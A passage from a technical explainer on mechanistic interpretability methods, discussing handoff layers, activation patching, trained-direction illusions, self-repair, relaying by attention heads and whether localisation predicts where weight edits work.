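The direction rotates a lot within a region. The absolute cosine similarity between the directions at a region's first and last layers averages 0.285. By comparison, two estimates at the same layer, made from separate halves of the passages, have a similarity of about 0.97 in most of the models he checked. He made this check where separation peaks, so noisier estimates at a region's first layer could explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it.

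The evidence that directions then settle is weaker. Henry compares the direction at the end of a region with the one at its handoff layer. In 493 of 1,091 regions, the handoff layer and the end of the region are both the model's last layer, so the similarity is 1.000 by construction. Excluding these regions lowers the mean similarity from 0.906 to 0.828, and about half of the remaining regions exceed 0.85. The comparison also covers only one step, so it can't show that a direction persists to the output.

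In 23 of the models, the mean relative depth of the handoff layer ranges from 0.629 for specificity (how detailed a passage is) to 0.911 for threat severity. These figures use each concept's highest-scoring region. The mean can hide large differences between models. For moral valence, the mean is 0.728 but the median is 0.917. Handoff layers also tend to be late partly because every concept's deepest region ends at the last layer.

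The choice of region can even reverse a trend. Henry reports these mean relative depths for the smallest and largest models in the Pythia family:

| Region used for each concept | Pythia-70M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Shallowest | 0.627 | 0.412 |
| Average over all regions | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Highest-scoring | 0.725 | 0.874 |
| Deepest | 0.833 | 0.972 |

The handoff is earlier in the larger model under the first two conventions and later under the other two. The last row reflects only the number of layers, because the deepest handoff is always at the last layer. Henry lists 6 and 36 layers for these models, which gives values of 5/6 and 35/36.

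Henry calculates directions from unmodified runs, so this handoff is geometric rather than causal. The directions show how the last token's states differ, but not whether the model uses the difference or whether later attention could still supply the same information from other tokens. A direction can also keep rotating after all the information has arrived, because MLPs continue to change the state.

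Henry tests the directions causally by removing them from the residual stream. Removing a concept's direction u from a state h gives h − (h·u)u. Across 472 combinations of model and concept, removing the concept's direction at the handoff layers reduced the separation in the last layer by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. Later layers therefore preserve or build on the direction. However, the test only measures separation inside the model, and Henry has not yet tested whether the removal changes the model's output.

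These removals don't show that the handoff layer is special either. Removing the direction there reduced the final separation more than removing it at the region's peak in 341 of 493 cases. But the handoff layer is never shallower than the peak, so the model has fewer layers left in which to restore the concept. When Henry compared the handoff layers with the same number of other layers at similar depths, removal at the handoff layer had the larger effect in only 263 cases, or 53%, which is close to chance.

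The first version had reported an advantage of 32.5 percentage points over a control at the same depth. That control removed the direction at one layer, whereas the handoff condition removed it at every region's handoff layer, often several layers at once. The exact handoff layer is also unstable. In a test on eight models, two halves of the same passages gave the same layer only 55% of the time.

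### Whether deeper models add steps or stretch them

Comparing models by relative depth makes most sense if a deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. If it uses the extra layers for new steps at the end, comparing them by absolute layer number may work better. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) tested this by training linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps predicted the larger model's states best when the two layers had about the same relative depth. The paper concludes that the larger model mostly splits the same computation into smaller steps.

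That is some support for using relative depth, but it comes from one pair of models in one family. A linear map can also succeed because two states contain similar information, even if the models computed it differently. Both networks start from token embeddings and end with predictions, so we would expect some match between their early layers and between their late layers.

Csordás and colleagues also measured how much later layers depend on earlier ones in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten grade-school math problems and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

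change = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what the later layer normally adds to the residual stream and c′ is what it adds after the skip. They used the largest change over tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half often had a large effect on later layers, while skipping one in the second half had much less, even though the second-half layers were about equally important for the output. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect only at later ones, the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers near the top.

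These results suggest that later tokens mostly read what the first half of the network has computed at earlier tokens. In another test, on an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing one token's state with an average state changed the answer only at layers up to about the middle of the network. This fits the handoff depths for addition in Llama-3-8B.

They found no sign that models use later layers for harder problems. Their depth score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. It did not increase with the difficulty of competition math problems or with the number of steps in factual questions. This doesn't rule out a shift like the three-layer one in Gemma-3-4B. The score averages over the whole network, and the researchers used only 20 examples for each level of difficulty, so the comparison could easily miss a small change in one transfer. The result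 may also depend on training, because small models they trained from scratch on math problems did use more layers for later steps.

In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured dependence between neighbouring layers more directly. If layers i and j add g_i and g_j to the residual stream, their joint component for an input state h is

U = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

This is the change in layer j's contribution caused by layer i. It is zero if layer j would add the same vector without layer i. For longer runs of layers, Kim and Lim use inclusion–exclusion to remove the effects of smaller subsets. They then divide the length of the resulting vector by the length of the last layer's normal contribution. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a share of that contribution.

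The table gives their averages over all runs of neighbouring layers, at the earliest available checkpoint and at the last one in the study:

| Model | Layers | Two layers, first → last checkpoint | Six layers, first → last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 0.43 → 0.69 | 0.06 → 1.38 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | 0.39 → 0.80 | 0.07 → 1.08 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 0.35 → 0.62 | 0.02 → 0.98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.35 → 0.58 | 0.02 → 1.23 |
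| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.02 → 0.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 1.40 |
| Amber-7B | 32 | 0.30 → 0.52 | 0.03 → 0.37 |

The joint component grew in every model and for every number of layers from two to six. Removing it increased perplexity more than removing a random vector of the same length in all 35 comparisons, although the margin in Amber was sometimes tiny.

At the last checkpoint, pairs of layers depend on each other less in deeper models, as one might expect if these models take smaller steps. But the same pattern appears at the first checkpoints, so it could come from the architecture or initialisation. For runs of six layers, dependence has no consistent relation to model depth. Kim and Lim did not set out to test whether deeper models spread the same computation over more layers, and their data are not enough to tell.

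Their results partly agree with the division into halves that Csordás and colleagues describe. In all five Pythia models, the run of four layers with the largest joint component begins no later than layer 5. But in Amber it covers layers 27 to 30 of 32, so strong dependence between layers isn't always confined to the first half. Kim and Lim compute their intervals for the growth during training by resampling runs of layers rather than texts, so the intervals show variation across depth but not how much the results would change with other texts.

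### Late layers with another model's early layers

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version is also difficult because a late layer's effect depends on the state it receives. Zhou (2026) examined this in *Same Targets, Different Computation* by swapping the late layers of base and instruction-tuned models in five pairs, with model sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The late layers begin at about 60% of the depth. Zhou copied the states at all positions across the boundary and let the late layers compute their own keys and values.

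On each of about 600 prompts, Zhou found the first token on which the two models disagreed. The output measure is the logit of the tuned model's choice minus that of the base model's choice. Replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones raised this difference by 0.76 logits when the early layers came from the base model, and by 2.44 when the early layers came from the tuned model. The first increase is the late layers' denoising effect, the second is their noising effect, and the difference between the two, 1.68, is the interaction. Someone who studied only the tuned model would see the 2.44 effect and could mistake it for a property of the late layers alone.

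The interaction was positive for all five pairs. Its 95% interval, from 1.60 to 1.76, comes from resampling prompts within each pair and weighting the pairs equally, so it describes these models, not instruction-tuned models in general. The choice of token also inflates the interaction, which was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements.

The size of the interaction also depends on where the "late" layers begin. It was 1.80 logits when the swap started halfway through the network, 1.15 when it started at 80% of the depth, and 0.34 when it covered only the last layer. Effects from two studies of late layers are therefore comparable only if both studies use the same boundary.

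Some late layers work almost equally well with input from either model's early layers. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics. On math prompts, its late layers added 3.43 logits with the base model's early layers and 3.28 with its own. A large late effect can therefore occur with almost no interaction.

To find out what could cause the difference, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One version learned to follow ordinary requests for these formats, and the other learned made-up codes for them, with identical training answers. Using codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. The interaction increased in all six training runs, by between 2.1 and 9.5 logits. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers can already represent a familiar request, but must learn during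 fine-tuning what a code means before the late layers can act on it. The results fit this explanation, but Zhou did not trace how either model processes the codes.

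## What a layer profile does and does not show about mechanism

Copying the last token's state changes Llama-3-8B's answer to a three-digit sum only from layer 17 on. It is tempting to conclude that the model adds the numbers in layer 17, but this goes beyond the measurement. It assumes that

1. the profile changes at layer 17 because the network starts to use something there
2. the intervention reveals a computation that the network also performs when nobody intervenes
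3. the layer and position that carry the effect also compute the answer
4. no other route would have produced the answer if this one had been missing.

Each of these claims can be false while the others are true. For the sums, only the third is weak. In Mamidanna and colleagues' experiments, the last token collects the operands by layer 17, but the sum becomes readable at that token only about eight layers later.

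### Information that is readable but not used

Many layer profiles plot how accurately a probe reads a variable at each depth. A peak in such a profile doesn't show that the model uses the variable at that depth, as the rhyme probes at the newline illustrated. Nobody can specify in advance which intermediate results the model should need for rhymes, but *Represented Is Not Computed* (Darade and Thorat, 2026) uses an arithmetic task for which they can be specified.

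Their models receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and have to output the digit of N at that position in base B:

y = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

In base 16, for example, 255 has the digits 15 and 15, so the answer is 15 for D = 0 and D = 1, and 0 for D = 2. The formula suggests computing B^D, dividing N by it, rounding down and taking the remainder. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers from different random initialisations. The models averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of numbers and bases held out from training.

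Each test prompt contains N, B and D, in that order, followed by a marker where the model predicts the first digit of its two-digit answer. Linear probes decode the steps of the formula very well. R² is the share of a quantity's variance that the probe predicts, and layer numbering starts at 0.

| Quantity | Position where the probe works best | Layer | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D's digit | 0 | 1.00 |
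| N / B^D | D's digit | 2 | 0.96 |
| ⌊N / B^D⌋ | D's digit | 2 | 0.96 |
| The answer | First answer digit | 9 | 0.94 |

Much of what the probe finds comes from the architecture and the way the prompt encodes numbers, although the pattern looks like the procedure carried out in order, with the quotient computed at D's digit and then sent to the output. The quotients are already quite readable in untrained networks with random weights. At D's digit, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. The probes still score much higher than a linear regression on the raw values of N, B and D, which reaches 0.25 to 0.50.

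Darade and Thorat next masked attention from the output positions to D's digit, in a growing range of layers:

| Masked layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

The output positions evidently read from D's digit mostly in the first few layers, above all in layer 1, which reads the state that layer 0 produced. The quotients are most readable slightly later, but they are already quite readable after layer 0, so the masks can't show whether the output reads the quotient or just D.

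The researchers patched keys and values to test whether the output positions read a quotient at D's digit. They paired each base prompt with three source prompts, one differing only in N, one only in B and one only in D. In every layer, the output positions read the source run's keys and values at D's digit, while everything else stayed as in the base run. If they were reading a quotient there, changing N or B should have changed the answer. The models gave the base prompt's answer every time when the source prompt differed in N or B, and the source prompt's answer in 99.84% of cases when it differed in D.

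Any transformer would produce the last figure, as with the swapped labels in Gao and Gao's experiment, because these prompts differ only at the token whose keys and values the researchers replaced. That figure is therefore weak evidence about mechanism, and the other two results are more informative. D's digit comes after N and B and holds information about both, so it could have passed this information on, but the output did not respond to it. The result of patching layer 1 alone was not guaranteed either. It produced the source prompt's answer in 67.6% of cases on average, although one model reached only 43%.

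A defender of the staged procedure could object that the output positions can also read N and B directly from the N and B tokens, which in the patched run contradict the foreign quotient and might override it. Darade and Thorat largely answer this objection with a further experiment. They searched for a smaller circuit by keeping only the attention routes whose removal clearly lowered accuracy, about a fifth of the candidates. In the circuits they found, D's digit can't read N or B and so can't hold a quotient, yet the models still get 93.4% of the answers right.

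Darade and Thorat show that the models don't compute the quotient where the probe reads it best and then send it to the output. The output positions may still compute a quotient themselves after collecting the three inputs. Darade and Thorat did not analyze that part of the computation, and they don't claim that the models avoid the formula.

### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution is another way to draw a profile without intervening. Because the final state is a sum, a researcher can multiply any head's or MLP's output by the output matrix, after allowing for the final normalisation, to see how much it adds to the logit difference. These contributions add up to the full logit difference, but they are not a complete account of the answer, because the method assumes that each one reaches the output unchanged and later layers can remove it.

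In GELU-4L, a language model with four layers, one head in the first layer writes a vector that six heads in the third layer largely cancel by adding nearly its opposite. The cancellation depends on these heads reading the vector, because most of it stays in the residual stream if it is missing from the values they read. For the prompt "I went to university at Michigan", direct logit attribution assigns the first-layer head a notable contribution to the next word, "State". This attributed contribution hardly changes if the head receives unrelated text instead, so the head can't be contributing anything about Michigan.

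Whole-state patching avoids this problem because the later layers run again after the patch, so any erasure still happens. Attribution is also safer for the last layers, because few layers follow that could erase their output.

### Effects that the intervention creates

An intervention that changes the answer has a causal effect, but the network may not use the same route on its own. This difference matters most when researchers train the intervention, as with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method used to find the directions for the weekday questions. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a single trained direction often moves the answer further than the whole state that contains it.

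Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and w the gradient of the output measure, the direction in which a small change of the state raises it fastest. For small changes, patching the whole state has the effect w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 adds only the part of Δ that lies along d, so

effect of d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

These effects add up to w·Δ over a complete set of perpendicular directions. So the effect of one direction can exceed that total only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

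Suppose Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state then has an effect of 1, patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and patching along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway patch moves the state along the second coordinate, where the two prompts don't differ, and the perpendicular patch would move it back. The additional 0.207 is therefore not an effect of changing the prompt.

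In a more extreme case, w = (0, 1). The output depends only on the second coordinate, while the prompt changes only the first, so patching the whole state does nothing. But patching along the halfway direction adds (0.5, 0.5) to the state and changes the output by 0.5. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction combines a part that varies with the prompt but doesn't affect the output with a dormant part that affects the output but normally doesn't vary.

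If θ is the angle between w and Δ, and is below 90°, the largest effect of any one direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last layer's output on tasks with two possible answers, which gives a maximum ratio of about 3.3. Whether a method reaches that maximum depends on its training objective. They trained DAS with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability of the source answer. The trained direction's effect exceeded the total effect T in 1,096 of the 1,124 cases where some direction's effect could. When they started from the same initial directions but trained DAS to match T, the effect ended up a median of 3.0% away from T. Most of the excess therefore comes from the training objective.

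A trained direction can distort a depth profile in the middle of the network. One prompt for Qwen2.5-0.5B is the film review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At layer 2, copying the verb's whole state moves the answer by about half of T. At layer 10, copying the whole state moves it by only 0.09 T, but patching along the trained direction moves it by 0.86 T. The trained direction's effect also falls to 0.09 T if the attention weights after layer 10 stay at their base-run values, so it works mainly by making later positions attend to the verb. A researcher who plotted only trained directions would think that the verb still controlled the answer at layer 10.

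Tanyel and Ayvaz mapped six models with up to a billion parameters. The trained direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and position. At 4,300 of these, they detected no positive effect of the whole state, even when they patched it together with another part of the sentence. The trained direction's effects there were mostly small, with a median of 0.04 T.

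Researchers disagree about whether dormant pathways are illusions. Makelov and colleagues argue that any MLP layer between two communicating components is likely to contain a misleading direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that in Makelov and colleagues' IOI experiments, patching such a direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could also be described as containing two directions that both represent the variable and normally cancel, but they find it implausible that this would be true of so many layers. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that well-supported cases can be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

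The two sides are partly answering different questions. A dormant pathway is a real property of the weights, and it matters for knowing what the network could be made to do. A handoff claim is about the route the network took to an answer on ordinary prompts. The effect of the whole state is better evidence about that route, because the whole state contains everything the network computed there and nothing that training added.

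A direction that is part of the mechanism can also have a larger effect than the whole state, so a larger effect doesn't prove an illusion. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in the residual stream, and further experiments confirmed that it was part of the IOI mechanism. It lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

The comparison is harder for the weekday questions, because copying the whole state transfers both the offset and the day, while each set of trained directions should transfer only one variable. However, the whole-state patches in that study independently support the timing it reports.

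### States the network never produces

Untrained interventions can also create effects, by putting the network into a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric example. Suppose that the natural states for some class of inputs fill a disk of radius r, and that two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) from its centre. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and so outside the disk. For almost any other shape, they prove, some swaps of coordinates also leave the set of natural states. They found such departures in practice for three common methods: patching along the difference between two averages, replacing a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. (A sparse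 autoencoder is a network that breaks a state down into many features, few of which are active at once.)

They do not conclude that these methods are invalid. A departure from natural states is harmless for most purposes if later layers ignore its direction, or if the state stays in a region that leads to the same behaviour. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is inactive in natural states, particularly when the resulting answer is the one the researcher expected. Whether it matters also depends on the claim, because a patch can correctly show which outputs a state permits while misrepresenting how the network normally reaches them.

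Whole-state patching copies vectors that the network has produced, but the resulting combination of vectors may be new. If a researcher copies the answer position's state from "120+514" into a run on "120+303", that position may hold 514 while the operand's token holds 303, a combination that no prompt would cause. This mismatch has little effect after the handoff, because the answer no longer depends on later attention to the operand's token. It is most likely to matter in the middle layers, where both positions still influence the answer.

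A simple control is to copy the state from a different prompt with the same answer. If this damages the model's answer, some of the effect of the original patch may come from the mismatch between contexts rather than the information the researcher meant to transfer.

### Relaying a result and producing it

A layer can carry an effect without computing anything. The residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote unless something cancels it. A result written at layer 5 can therefore make patching succeed at every layer from 5 to 20, even if the layers in between do not change it.

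Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, try to separate the two cases. Using Gemma 2 2B, they fit a linear map M and a constant vector b that predict a token's state k layers later from its state at layer l. They then test the prediction one feature at a time, where a feature is a direction d found by a sparse autoencoder:

actual strength = d · h(i, l+k)

predicted strength = d · (M h(i, l) + b)

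If the two agree closely, the layers in between probably relayed the feature. If they don't, later layers may have produced it or transformed it nonlinearly.

For features at layer 10, many predictions from one or four layers earlier had an R² above 0.95. Predictions became worse over longer distances, and fewer features at layer 20 were predictable even from nearby layers. Szablewski and Masiak also estimated how many dimensions of the state the network relays linearly. They calculate a correlation ρ for each of a set of independent directions, which measures how well the earlier state predicts the later one along it, and then

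effective dimensions = (Σ ρ²)² / Σ (ρ²)²

If the earlier state predicted 1,000 directions perfectly and the rest not at all, the estimate would be 1,000. For layer 10, which has 2,304 dimensions, the estimate is 2,198 across one layer, 1,453 across seven and 1,291 across ten.

A good prediction is only moderate evidence of relaying, because the linear map is a kind of probe. Suppose an early layer records that a review contains the word "terrible", and a later layer uses this to compute that the review is negative. The linear map may predict the later feature very well from the early state, even though the later layer computed that feature.

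A poor prediction is ambiguous too. An MLP at the same token may have produced the feature, or attention may have brought it from another token that had held it for many layers. The second case would be a handoff between tokens. Szablewski and Masiak compare each token only with itself, so their current method can't distinguish such a handoff from a new computation. They mention this limitation and note that they tested only one model.

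An attention head can also relay a result. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly until a persuasive passage argues for a wrong option. In Llama-3, replacing the output of head 24 in layer 17 with its output when the passage is absent raises the probability of the correct option by an average of 47.28 percentage points, in examples where the passage had changed the answer. This effect alone does not show that the model weighs up the argument in layer 17, because the head could be relaying a result computed elsewhere.

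But when Sun and colleagues replaced only the head's attention weights and left the values it reads unchanged, the probability still rose by 42.10 points, about nine tenths as much. The head mostly copies the option it attends to. Persuasion changes which option that is, and this depends largely on a single direction in the states of the option tokens. Attention heads several layers earlier attend to keywords in the passage and then alter the states along this direction. The persuasive text has therefore had most of its effect, at other tokens, before the head in layer 17 moves the selected option to the answer position.

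Knowing where the answer arrives is enough for some purposes. For example, the output of this head is a sensible place to check whether persuasion has succeeded. But an explanation of how the passage persuades the model has to include the earlier heads.

### Replaying and freezing attention patterns

Patching the earlier heads changes the answer, and so does patching the head in layer 17. These two facts don't establish that the earlier heads act through the later one, since they could affect the answer by separate routes. Sun and colleagues tested the connection in two ways:

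- **Freeze.** Patch the earlier layers, but hold the attention weights of the later heads at the values they have without the patch. If the answer no longer changes, the effect depends on those weights.
- **Replay.** Leave the earlier layers alone and copy only the later heads' attention weights from the patched run into a fresh one. If the answer changes anyway, the weights are enough to transmit the effect.

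Freezing and replaying the attention weights are the two mixed runs of a mediation analysis, with those weights as the mediator. Patching the earlier layers while freezing the weights at their original values leaves the pure direct effect. Replaying the patched run's weights without patching the earlier layers gives the pure indirect effect. For example, if patching the earlier layers moves the answer by 10, freezing leaves a change of 1, and replaying produces a change of 8, the remaining 1 is the interaction. If both tests had given 10, the attention weights would have been one of two redundant routes.

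Sun and colleagues found that freezing suppressed the changes in the answer, while replaying reproduced much of the effect. Together, these results are much stronger evidence for a chain from the earlier heads to the later ones than two peaks in a layer profile would be. The researchers tested questions with four fixed options and leave open whether the same circuit operates when the model writes freely.

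Tanyel and Ayvaz used freezing for a different purpose, holding all attention weights after the patched layer at their base-run values. Summed over all the places they tested, whole-state patching kept 90% of its effect, while the trained directions kept 61%. On their tasks, then, most of the natural effect travelled through the values that heads read rather than through changes in attention weights. But a large effect through attention weights isn't necessarily a sign of an artefact, since a real difference between two prompts in the persuasion study works mainly through those weights.

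### Other routes and self-repair

When removing a component doesn't change the answer, the network may not have used that component, or another may have compensated for its loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described this kind of compensation in large language models and called it the Hydra effect. The backup name movers of the IOI circuit are a smaller example.

Self-repair can look just like erasure. In the following invented example, a head writes +3 to the logit difference, and other heads come after it:

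| | Head's own contribution | Later heads, normal run | Total, normal run | Later heads, head ablated | Total, head ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later heads erase it | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later heads replace it | +3 | 0 | 3 | +3 | 3 |

A head can have a direct logit attribution of 3 and still show no effect when ablated in two different cases. In one, later heads normally cancel the head's output, so it contributes nothing to the answer. In the other, the head produces the whole logit difference, and later heads replace its contribution only when it is ablated. The researcher can distinguish the two by measuring what the later heads contribute when nothing is ablated. Freezing the later heads at their normal outputs while ablating the head would not help, because the total drops by 3 in both cases.

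Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* that a property can matter a great deal even though the head that encodes it best does not. They used AION-1, which processes astronomical data with a 12-block transformer, to estimate redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe. Brightness measurements alone give an R² of 0.869, and adding an image of the galaxy raises this to 0.931.

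The experiment tested where the image contributes by replacing it with another galaxy's image, which lowered R² to −0.13 (a negative value means the estimates are worse than always guessing the average). Restoring only the first block's original contribution brought R² back to 0.931. Inserting only that block's contribution from the replaced-image run into a normal run lowered R² to −0.11, and no other block passed both tests.

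One head in the first block seemed to measure how spread out a galaxy is. A probe on the head's output predicted this spread with an R² of 0.767, compared with 0.643 for the next best head, and the head's attention pattern fitted the same interpretation. Yet ablating the head had a negligible effect on the redshift estimates.

The model seems to use a galaxy's size. When the researchers replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556, and it fell most for the most extended galaxies. The information about size is spread across several heads. After the researchers erased it from the first block's output, a probe could read it again one layer later.

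Another head in the same block shows the opposite pattern. Information about dust in the galaxy is hard to read anywhere in the model, but this head is necessary for most of the benefit from images, especially for the dustiest galaxies. It is also nearly sufficient within its block, since most of the benefit remains when it is the only active head there. Zhang and colleagues tested several operations that an astronomer might expect the head to perform, but none explained its behaviour, so they still don't know what it computes even though they have located it precisely.

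A researcher can use a profile to argue that a state carried the answer in a particular run without proving that nothing else could have done so. Ruling out other routes matters for claims that the network depends on the state, or that removing it will remove the behaviour. Those claims require noising or ablation and, where a backup is likely, removing the state and its possible backups together.

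### Does localisation predict where editing works?

Editing one MLP's weight matrix can change a fact even in a layer where the fact supposedly isn't stored, according to Makelov and colleagues' description of a 2023 result by Hase and colleagues. Meng and colleagues had followed causal tracing with this kind of edit, reasoning that if a profile identifies the layers that store a fact, changing the weights in those layers should be the best way to change the fact.

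Makelov and colleagues explain this using dormant pathways. Let W be the MLP's output matrix and x its hidden activation on a prompt about the fact. A patch that moves x by c along a direction v changes the MLP's output by c·Wv. A rank-one edit replaces W with W + (Wv)kᵀ, which changes the output by (k·x)·Wv. If the editor chooses k so that k·x = c, the two changes are identical. An edit can therefore activate a dormant pathway, as a patch can, in a layer that normally contributes nothing to recalling the fact. The edit's success shows that later layers respond to the vector it adds.

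The causal tracing results still hold as a description of the unedited network. Tracing restores a fact the model has already learned, while editing installs a new one, and there is no strong reason to expect the same place to be best for both. But a successful edit can't confirm a localisation unless edits elsewhere fail.

The same limit applies to handoffs. In Gemma-3-4B, copying another country's state into the country's token after layer 22 no longer changes the capital the model gives, so a natural change at that token is unlikely to matter that late in the network. A trained edit could still work there, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found thousands of places where trained directions had effects but natural states had no detectable effect.

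In the persuasion study, localisation predicted where an edit would work, which it had not done for facts. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the way the late heads compute their keys. In four models, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and left about 95% of the answers to unpersuasive prompts unchanged. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. Corrections trained in the same way on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

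Even so, the correction might stop persuasion without reversing what the passage does. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn more generally that a safety edit trained to remove a behaviour could suppress it through a route the network doesn't normally use and leave the original route in place.
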